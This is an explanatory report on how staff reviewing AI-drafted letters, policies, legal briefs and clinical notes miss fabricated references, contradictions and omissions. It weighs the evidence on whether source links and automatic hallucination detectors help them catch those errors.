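# Features that help staff catch fabricated content in AI-drafted documents, and the evidence that they work

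## What is a hallucination in a drafted document, and how often do reviewers miss one?

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a statement in a language model's text that neither the supplied sources nor the facts support. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Staff in government offices, hospitals, law firms and police forces now use these programs to draft letters, reports and case notes. The reviewer is the staff member who checks a draft and then signs, sends or files it. An uncaught error is any error still in the document at that point.

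Some drafting tools help reviewers find errors by linking each statement to its source, highlighting doubtful passages or displaying the model's reasoning. Others let the reviewer edit the prompt and generate a new draft, or prevent signing until the reviewer has read the text. Reviewers may like an aid, or finish sooner with it, and still sign documents with as many errors as before. Evaluating an aid therefore requires comparing the number of errors reviewers miss with it and without it.

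### Why language models produce fluent false statements

During training, a model learns which words tend to follow which in a very large body of text. Well-known facts appear in that text many times, but the page range of an obscure law article may appear once or never. The format of a citation (surname, year, title, volume, pages) appears constantly, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation with false details that reads as smoothly as an accurate one.

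Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucinations statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They treat the problem as one of classifying statements as true or false. A model that cannot tell the two apart will produce some false statements. They explain that later training has not removed these errors because most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

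Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining even when p is 0.05. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and answering would score better only when p was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of existing tests, since adding tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

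Someone who asks for a draft usually supplies the source, but the model can still invent content. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists older programs that turned data into prose, translated texts or summarised documents, and that produced plausible sentences with no basis in their input. Even clerical work carries the risk. News For Wombats' *Re* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher P.D. Magnus, gives the example of changing the citation style of a bibliography. A reference manager stores the content of each entry apart from its formatting. A language model has "no coded boundary" between the two and generates the whole list afresh, so names, titles and numbers may shift towards whatever is statistically common. Magnus offers this as a reason for caution and reports no test of it, but a consulting firm's report to the Australian government, discussed later in this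 section, closely fits his description.

### Four kinds of error

- An unsupported statement has no basis in the source. Doctor and patient never discuss allergies, and the draft note has "no known allergies".
- A contradiction conflicts with the source. The doctor prescribes 5 mg, and the draft has 50 mg.
- An invented reference points to a work that does not exist. The draft cites a 2021 book that its supposed author never wrote.
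- An omission leaves out something important. The doctor tells the patient to stop a blood thinner before surgery, and the draft letter does not mention it.

An omission is not a hallucination, because it adds nothing false to the document. But it can do as much harm, and researchers often count the two together.

Each kind needs a different check. A reviewer can identify a contradiction from a single passage in the source, but must go through the entire source to establish that a statement has no support. To identify an invented reference, the reviewer must look outside the supplied material, in a library catalogue or on a journal's website. An omission leaves no text in the draft to check, so the reviewer can find it only by starting from the source and looking for what the draft leaves out.

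Some errors do not fit neatly into one category. A draft may cite a real article under the wrong title, or cite it correctly but for a claim it does not make. A reviewer who only checks that the article exists will miss the second error.

### From prompt to signature

A doctor might draft a hospital letter by giving a model a prompt and a transcript of the appointment. If the transcript has the wrong drug name, the draft probably will too, so comparing the two won't reveal the error, and only someone who remembers the appointment can catch it.

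Before the doctor sees the draft, a detector may scan it for doubtful passages. Its success depends on its recall (the share of real errors it flags) and its precision (the share of its flags that are real errors). The doctor then reads the draft and can notice statements that conflict with their own knowledge or with another paragraph. Comparing the draft with the transcript reveals more errors but takes longer. In a government office, a colleague, a quality-assurance team or a minister may read the text again. The final step is signing, which some police software blocks until the officer has shown signs of reading the report. After the document is signed, only outside readers can find an error.

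The outcome of all this checking fits in one line:

uncaught errors = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. If a draft has ten errors and the catch rate is 70 percent, three remain. An aid can help by reducing the number of errors in the draft or by raising the catch rate, but improving one can worsen the other. Suppose a better model halves the errors from ten to five, but reviewers trust it more and their catch rate falls from 60 to 20 percent. Four errors still remain after review (10 × 0.4 before the change, 5 × 0.8 after).

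A single catch rate can obscure large differences between types of error. Suppose a draft contains eight contradictions and two invented references, and a reviewer catches six of the contradictions but never looks up the references. The overall catch rate is 60 percent, but the rate for references is zero. With a second reader, the number of remaining errors is multiplied by (1 − that reader's catch rate), provided that the two readers do not overlook the same errors. If neither looks up the references, that factor is 1 for references, and both invented references remain. The formula covers only errors that were in the original draft, so mistakes that a reviewer adds while editing need a separate count.

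### What has got through in official documents

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it sixteen days later. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he confirmed that the reference list contained "various fictitious sources" and said the most plausible explanation was "that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification". Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported the same explanation. The list had 67 entries, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. Six of them did not exist, according to a letter that the activist Zackie Achmat made public and that TechnoMag's *SA Minister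 Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces in part. Malatsi gave no number, so six is a minimum. One of the six was attributed to the South African Journal of Philosophy, with volume, issue and page numbers. Other fabricated entries named journals that do not exist, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI*.

The policy was supposed to be checked. Malatsi promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and the department had told reporters that the text went through many iterations from 2024 on. In September the minister described his side's comments on the drafts as "very, very robust" (quoted in Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). That same month, Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from Malatsi's own account.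 The two remarks are compatible, because people can argue hard over a policy's content through many drafts without looking at its reference list.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had similar trouble with two reports from October and November 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which takes the figure from the magazine Der Spiegel. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany had clicked on links that led nowhere. Links also break for other reasons, so the 26 need not all be hallucinations. But one supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and human errors, and said that it had allowed AI for "minor editorial revisions". The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur,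 Lella and colleagues, 2025), describes a stricter practice. It promises footnotes to primary sources "as much as possible" and thanks several outside networks for feedback and validation. The report's log has the entry "References edited" for December 2025 and again for January 2026, with no reason given.

The Australian case is the best documented, because freedom-of-information releases include the letters between the parties. The consulting firm Deloitte had reviewed the system that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. In a letter of 2 September 2025, Deloitte (2025) described two "publishing related tasks" that its team gave to generative AI at the end of the job: shortening an existing summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations using a full source list and a style guide that staff supplied.

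The report cited two books that their named author never wrote. One of them appeared on five pages, according to a journalist's query in correspondence released by DEWR (2025). The journalist also asked about a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. The report gave the article the wrong title and cited it to support a point about software architecture, but the article was about the conditions that governments attach to benefits. Paoli (2025) reports that the document also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

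Deloitte had trained the team to review all output against source materials. In its September letter, the firm maintained that a review took place and "corrected some errors", though not all. In an apology of 14 October, however, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Someone may have reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required, but the letters do not make this clear. DEWR wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" and asked for A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The firm then re-examined the whole report under its chief risk officer and delivered a corrected version on 26 September. DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records a further replacement on 3 February 2026 but does not specify what needed correction.

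In all three cases, outsiders found the errors after the institution had finished checking. If the published counts are right, about 9 percent of the South African references and 5 percent of ENISA's footnotes were still bad after review. Nobody has published how many errors the drafts contained before review, so these percentages don't show what share of the errors reviewers caught. Experimenters can measure that share by using drafts with known errors.

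### How many errors doctors miss without an aid

Some hospital systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through a website called a patient portal. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary-care doctors work through 18 such drafts (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, npj Digital Medicine, 2025). Four of the drafts contained a planted error, either a factual inaccuracy or a harmful omission.

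Medical Economics reported that at least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the problem adequately in each faulty draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. With a catch rate of about one third, the formula gives 4 × 2/3, or roughly 2.7 uncaught errors per doctor. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

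Seven to nine doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without editing it. Subtracting that range from the range for all misses leaves somewhere between four and eight doctors who edited each draft but didn't correct the error.

Editing is a poor measure of whether reviewers catch errors, but much of the research on live systems relies on it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it, and researchers commonly reported edit distance, a measure of how much the sent message differs from the draft. Edit distance can be high even when few errors are caught, because a doctor may soften the tone and cut two sentences but miss a wrong dose. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)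 describes a large study of a live portal, where AI drafts introduced errors and extraneous details that gave physicians more to edit. The errors therefore don't occur only in the simulation, but their presence in drafts doesn't establish how many reached patients.

Twenty doctors is a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the usual 95 percent interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43 to 82 percent. All the doctors saw the same four errors, and others might have been easier or harder to spot. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were in a study. The figures also don't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

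The miss rate does not carry over to an office worker reviewing a long policy document, either. A doctor can recognise a false medical claim from memory, but hardly anyone can recognise a false page number that way, so the catch rate for invented references depends almost entirely on whether somebody looks them up. An office that routinely checks references could do far better than the doctors did, and one that never checks them will catch almost none of the invented ones.

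### Automation bias, and why rare errors are harder to notice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could explain the doctors' misses, but the simulation does not separate it from other causes. A doctor may have been short of time or may not have known the fact in question. A study could isolate the bias by giving two groups the same faulty text, telling one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that a program did, and comparing the miss rates.

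Drafts in particular are likely to produce this bias. Checking a sentence may take several minutes, while leaving it as it stands takes no effort. Fabricated content is also hard to spot from the wording. A person who half remembers a reference often leaves out the year or page number, but a model fills in the page number whether or not the article exists. And reviewers who have checked many drafts and found them sound have reasonably learned that checking seldom turns up a problem.

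That last reason grows stronger as errors get rarer, and elementary decision theory gives the size of the effect. Suppose a reviewer checks a passage only when it looks doubtful. Let p be the share of passages that contain an error, M the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a needless check. Let L stand for how doubtful a passage looks, so that L = 3 means that false passages look this way three times as often as true ones. The odds that the passage is false are then L × p / (1 − p), and a check is worth its cost when those odds exceed F / M. Rearranged:

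L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

If missing an error is as bad as checking a correct passage, and half the passages are wrong, the threshold is 1, and anything that looks slightly off deserves a check. At the rate reported for ENISA, 26 in 492, the threshold is about 18. An equally able and diligent reviewer will therefore accept passages that they would have checked in a draft with more errors.

The threshold falls again as missed errors become more harmful, and it returns to 1 if a miss is 18 times as bad as a needless check. But the reviewer bears F, the working time lost to a needless check, while most of M, the harm from a miss, falls on the institution, so an official with a deadline and a minister who has to withdraw a policy would put different numbers into the formula.

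Invented references look just like real ones, so L is close to 1 for every entry in the list, and reviewers can't pick out the bad ones by how suspicious they look. Either all the references are worth checking or none are. Heise quotes one of the German researchers as saying that "all it would have taken was one click". One click was enough for any single footnote, but the report had 492. Opening every link, at ten seconds each, would take 82 minutes and expose the dead ones. Reading each page for two minutes to see whether it supports the claim would take more than 16 hours.

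In the doctors' simulation, 4 of 18 drafts were faulty, a much higher rate than a good drafting tool should produce. If reviewers do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, as described, their catch rate in daily work could be below one third. A better model would still help these doctors. They missed 2.7 of the four errors on average, so a model that made only two would let fewer through even if they stopped checking altogether. In an office with careful reviewers, however, a better model could let more errors through. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of four errors miss 0.4 on average, but if the model makes only two errors and their catch rate slips to 70 percent, they miss 0.6.

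## Does linking each statement to its source help staff check it?

A source link is a citation, quotation or click-through that connects a generated statement to the passage it rests on. The reviewer no longer has to search for the passage, so a link lowers F, the effort spent on a needless check, and makes it worth checking statements that look only slightly doubtful. If links cut F by 20 percent, the threshold at ENISA's reported error rate falls from about 18 to about 14. But a link can also make a false statement look better supported than it is. That lowers L, and the reviewer may then accept a statement they would have checked without the link.

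### Four designs, from a list to a single line

The least precise design is a list of sources at the end. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one for summaries of heart-failure patients' records. A program selects notes from before the patient's admission, and a language model extracts the relevant facts and writes a summary from them. The identifier, type and date of each note appear at the bottom. The listed notes all exist, because the program chose them before the model wrote anything. But a reviewer who doubts a sentence has to work out which note it came from and then find the line. The physicians who tried the summaries suggested references they could hover over, so that they wouldn't have to scroll down each time.

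A citation after each sentence lets staff check that sentence against one document. Many tools produce these citations through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to cite. A model that writes citations without a search can invent them, as probably happened with the South African policy. With RAG, the cited document usually exists, but it may not support the sentence that cites it.

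*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that forcing models to cite single sentences can make their citations less accurate, especially for the most capable models. Under that rule, the small model Llama-8B scored 0.536, ahead of the larger Llama-70B (0.398) and GPT-120B (0.393). When the models could cite bigger chunks of text, Llama-8B scored 0.547, Llama-70B 0.677 and GPT-120B 0.694. Bigger chunks give the reviewer more to read, and the paper leaves open how to balance that against citation accuracy.

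A quoted passage shows the reviewer the evidence directly. Eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. Software that copies a passage from the source reproduces it exactly, though the sentences around it may change its meaning. If the model writes out the quotation itself, it may invent one. A reviewer would have had to open the judgment to tell that the court quotation in Deloitte's report was fabricated.

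Some programs look for the evidence after the draft is written. *GenAudit* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to pick out the source sentences that bear on each statement in a finished text. People who checked its choices found 95 percent of them relevant. The evidence was enough to judge 86 percent of the text's sentences overall, but only 81 percent in summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, so a doctor would still have had to search the transcript for roughly one sentence in five.

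A click-through link takes the reader from a phrase to a specific line of a transcript or cell of a table. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, which creates the link as the text is written. For example, a model working from a table of basketball statistics writes the field name visitor.city instead of "Portland". A simple program then replaces the field name with the value in the table and keeps the link.

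Three members of the SymGen team judged the links in 20 game reports and found more than 99 percent of them correct. When a program instead searched the finished text for values that matched the table, only 35 to 46 percent of its links were correct, because a number such as 30 may appear in many cells. That is a crude way to link finished text to its source, and Krishna and colleagues' trained model does much better. SymGen needs data with named fields, which a recorded conversation lacks. It also does not constrain the words the model writes around each value, so a report can take both teams' scores from the right cells and still name the wrong winner.

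Tools in use vary in how much they link statements to sources. The UK Home Office tried two asylum tools, and only one had references.

### How a real citation can mislead

Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, once described a rule from a case called Arturo D. as good law and cited another case for it. That other case had overruled Arturo D., according to the researchers who found the problem, quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*

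A reviewer who checks only that the cited case exists will find that it does. Searching the case for "Arturo D." will presumably turn up a match too, since a court can hardly overrule a decision without discussing it. The reviewer will learn that the sentence has the law backwards only by reading what the court decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should examine how each claim relates to its authority, including the date and jurisdiction, because a real citation does not make a claim reliable.

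Errors are harder to notice when the source supports only part of a statement. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a summary with the sentence "His films include 'Blue Story' (2018) and 'The Old Guard' (2020)". The best evidence in the source is a sentence about the actor's leading role in Blue Story "in the same year", which the previous sentence gives as 2019. The Old Guard does not appear in the evidence. A reviewer who sees the first title in the linked sentence and moves on will miss the wrong date and the unsupported film.

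As this example suggests, a very precise link can hide context that a looser one would include. The consequences are more serious in medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two of the scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. A link from that statement could take staff to the clinician's original words, which seem to confirm it, without showing the retraction.

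Two of the scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. A link from that description would probably lead to a part of the transcript where the rash was discussed, which would support the rash but wouldn't show that anyone had examined it.

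### Legal research tools that promised real citations

*Legal RAG Hallucinations* collects several vendors' claims, including LexisNexis's advertisement of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in a preregistered study. Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database.

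The products differed a good deal. In a passage that barnoldlaw (2025) quotes from the paper, Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 percent, and Westlaw's hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. The answer about Arturo D., which comes from this test, cited a real case, so a tool's citations could all be genuine, as promised, and its answers could still mislead users.

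These figures are out of date because they describe products from 2024, although the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. According to LLRX, the paper doesn't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released that August.

A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), does not fill this gap. It put 200 questions of US law to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. All four AI products outscored the lawyers and were within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The published results include nothing from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. At least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*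 (2025). *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes each of the few evaluations as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks.

Most of what is known about the current products comes from individual cases. A US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings relied on Westlaw's AI for points of law and admitted not checking them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

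Such cases show that the problem persisted after the 2024 products, but not how often errors occur. The public tracker mentioned in *Commit or Abstain?* doesn't show this either. It lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) counted a little over four hundred such cases and attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots. A tool might also make errors that never reach a judge because many of its users are careful.

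### Checking time and errors found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check basketball summaries against a table of statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with SymGen's links to the table and two without. To make faulty summaries, the researchers replaced one number with another from the table that differed from it by at most two. Participants took 20 percent less time when they had links, but they were no better at telling correct summaries from faulty ones. They also felt 5 percent more confident, and 83 percent agreed that the links made the task easier.

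The type of error may explain the result. The false number came from a real cell, so it matched the cell behind its link. To catch it, a participant had to notice that the cell belonged to the wrong player or statistic. An office that gave its staff such links could expect them to finish sooner and feel more confident, but to miss as many errors as they would without them.

GenAudit raised the share of erroneous words that people caught from 62.2 to 79.4 percent when Krishna and colleagues gave them three minutes to check each summary of a news article. That would be a large gain in an office, but the links may not have caused it. The tool also marked suspect words in red and proposed corrections, and the experiment did not test the linked evidence on its own. The participants were the best four of 23 candidates, and a language model had inserted extra errors because the summaries contained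 so few. Less skilled reviewers facing rarer errors might gain more or less.

Links could also reduce false alarms, which may lead a reviewer to delete true statements. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), people marked errors in short texts that were based on longer descriptions. Experts rechecked a sample of the marks and found that slightly over half were on passages with no error. The researchers suspect that people marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source. If so, a link to the right line would have helped, but the paper did not test links.

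*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) tested another remedy for long sources, arranging the source documents on screen around the summary. Compared with a plain list, this layout improved people's accuracy by 33 percent when they picked out the document most relevant to the summary, but it made no measurable difference when they looked for the documents behind a single sentence. Finding the right document is also only the first step in a check, since a person can still misread it.

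### How often people open links

Most people in these studies did not open most of the links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI system called Theta answered every question and was wrong half of the time. Four of the answers came with three links each to real, relevant web pages. 189 participants never clicked a link, and only 45 clicked at least one in each of the four tasks that had links.

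The links still helped somewhat. When Theta gave a false answer without an explanation, 21.8 percent of participants answered correctly if they had no links and 31.8 percent if they did. When Theta added an explanation, the figures were 17.2 and 23.1 percent. Counting both kinds of false answer, participants opened a link in 154 of 616 cases, or 25 percent. They were right in 37.0 percent of those cases, against 24.2 percent when they left the links closed. The overall result is a weighted average:

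0.25 × 37.0 + 0.75 × 24.2 ≈ 27.4 percent

If everyone had opened a link and done as well as those who did, the share of false answers caught would have risen to 37 percent. Even that estimate may be too high, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Scores were low partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Each link also opened a whole web page, where participants still had to find the relevant line.

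In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people asked ChatGPT questions and could ask it for sources. They checked sources 30 times and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of those cases.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports low use of references in real chatbots too. People hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25 percent of references on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Hovering was more common than clicking on every platform, which suggests that people will look at evidence more often if they don't have to leave the page.

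In a survey of 1,000 regular AI users by Warren and colleagues, nearly 95 percent said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. One interviewee said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush, because checking them was extra work. Few of these people had documents to sign. A lawyer or doctor has more to lose from a false statement and may open more links, but also has more drafts to review.

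### Whether links raise trust in false statements

In Kim and colleagues' study, links made false answers look better justified but also helped some participants reject them. When false answers came without an explanation, links raised the average rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a scale of 1 to 7, while the share of participants who accepted the answer fell from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. Participants also became more confident in their own answers to these questions (from 4.92 to 5.43), although more than two thirds of those answers were still wrong.

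All of Theta's links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, so a reviewer who opened one could find the truth there. If a link leads to a page that seems to support the false statement, as with Arturo D., opening it may not raise the catch rate, but the link still adds trust.

Other experiments confirm that citations make text more persuasive. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust any more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some readers noticed the quality of the source. In *Search Arena* (2025), a comparison of AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. An organisation that chose its drafting tool based on which drafts staff preferred could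 therefore end up with a tool that adds more citations without making fewer errors.

Linking statements to sources may have only a small effect on trust. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, arithmetic or medicine. Some answers had source icons, and some stated how confident the system was. These features changed people's impressions slightly, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. But reviewers who sign a false statement usually don't learn that it is false before signing.

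### Links from a medical note to the conversation

Abridge sells a scribe with a click-through feature called Linked Evidence. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, when a clinician highlights text in the draft, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript. The clinician can then play the original audio. This is more useful than a link to the transcript alone, because the clinician can hear whether the software misheard a drug's name.

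No independent trial seems to have counted the errors that clinicians catch with Abridge's Linked Evidence. HLTH (2025) reports that the company's system caught 97 percent of fabrications in an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 consultations, against 82 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Those figures measure an automatic check of whether statements were supported, which did not require clinicians to click on anything.

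The closest independent evidence comes from Verma and colleagues. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes using only the hospital record and sometimes also using an AI summary with a list of its source notes. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy did not clearly differ either, at 86.7 percent with the summary and 88.1 percent without. Seven of the eight still believed the summaries would save them time.

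For 69.5 percent of the questions, physicians with a summary relied on it alone, although the full record was available. They valued the references, but that doesn't show they checked them. The study compared having a summary with having none, so it can't isolate the effect of the links. The researchers also did not plant errors. A direct test would give clinicians the same faulty notes with and without source links and count the errors they missed.

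Such links could help staff catch many errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of 565 notes, including invented patient identities and errors about allergies and medication. An invented allergy should have no matching passage in the transcript, so a missing link could warn the clinician. In Kim and colleagues' study, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that came without sources. The warning works only if the software leaves unsupported statements unlinked instead of attaching the nearest passage it can find.

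The figure of 31.3 percent depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had AI models try to refute each suspected error. In a sample, 9.3 percent of the suspected errors survived when the models were given a strict instruction, and 79.0 percent survived when they were given a lenient one. In a blind check, a doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings drawn at random from the final list, so most of the errors counted are probably real, but a more lenient standard would have added many more.

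### Why source links cannot reveal omissions

Each source link is attached to a statement in the draft, so omitted information has no link. If the draft leaves out the patient's instruction to stop a blood thinner, a reviewer could open every link, find every statement correct and still sign a dangerous letter.

The share of errors that are omissions therefore puts a ceiling on what links can do. If that share is s, and the reviewer uses only the links, then:

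highest possible catch rate = 1 − s

Links to sources don't expose omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to link. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the failures that Fox and colleagues verified, so a clinic that relied on links alone would catch at most about 77 percent, even if its staff never made a mistake in following them. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of errors, which lowers the maximum to between 46 and 14 percent. They argue that different counting standards could explain the whole difference.

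Automatic support checks can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such checker, which tell a model to examine each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. Following these instructions would not lead the model to look for information missing from the note.

By contrast, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) aims to show human checkers what a summary omits as well as which of its claims are unsupported. A scribe could similarly mark the parts of a transcript that no sentence in the note draws on. Much of a consultation is small talk and repetition, though, so the clinician would still have to read the marked passages and decide which belonged in the note.

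## How does software decide which passages to flag, and how often is it right?

Source links leave reviewers to decide which statements to check. A detector narrows the choice by giving each word, sentence or answer a score for how doubtful it is and flagging whatever scores above a set threshold. Researchers have five main ways of computing the score, which need different things:

| Method | Needs a source document? | Needs more than text from the drafting model? |
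|---|---|---|
| Low word probability | No | Yes, the probabilities |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | No | No |
| Trained classifier | Yes | No |
| Second language model as judge | Usually | No |
| Internal activity | Depends on the design | Yes, unless a second model processes the draft |

The last column matters because an office that uses a closed commercial model may receive only text from it. None of the five can reveal an omission, and neither can source links.

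### Low word probability

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one of the more likely ones. The simplest detector flags tokens that had a low probability when picked. If a model gave "50" a probability of 0.3 and the "mg" after it 0.98, the detector would flag the number but not the unit. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

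But a word may have a low probability only because other words would also fit. After "The patient", the words "reports", "says" and "describes" might each have a probability of about 0.3, even though all three would be true. A false statement that was common in the training text can also have a high probability.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that lacks a firm basis for an answer will often give a different one when someone asks again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

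1. The software puts the same question to the model several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. The software computes how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only a count of the answers in each group. If K answers form M groups, and p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second and so on, then:

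H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_M ln p_M)

Dividing H by ln K gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 1 when all ten have different meanings. If seven answers are G12C and three are G12D, H is 0.61 and the score is 0.27.

The program assigns that score to the question, so a draft with the correct target gets the same 0.27 as a draft with the wrong one. A threshold low enough to flag the false statement will also flag the true one. The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct date.

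Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For entropy computed from the exact wording, the figure was 69 percent. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and the answers were about a sentence long.

The method takes a lot of computation for a letter, which contains many statements. To test short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and collected three new answers to every question. At two questions per claim, a letter with 40 claims would need 240 extra answers. A reviewer can do a rough version of the same test by hand by pressing retry and comparing the two drafts.

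Comparing repeated answers can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on one set of questions, the small model Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten runs. Those errors have an entropy of zero, as do correct answers that never vary, so an entropy-based detector could catch at most about 88 percent of the hallucinations on that set unless it flagged everything. The paper's remedy is to retrain the drafting model to vary its answers more, which few offices that rent a commercial model could do.

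### Comparison with the source

If a draft is based on a transcript or report, a detector can compare it with that source. One way is to train a classifier on texts in which people have marked the unsupported words. The classifier then labels each word or sentence of a new draft as supported or unsupported by its source. The open-source tool LettuceDetect was trained this way on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 texts generated by six language models. GenAudit and Abridge's automatic check also compare a draft with its source.

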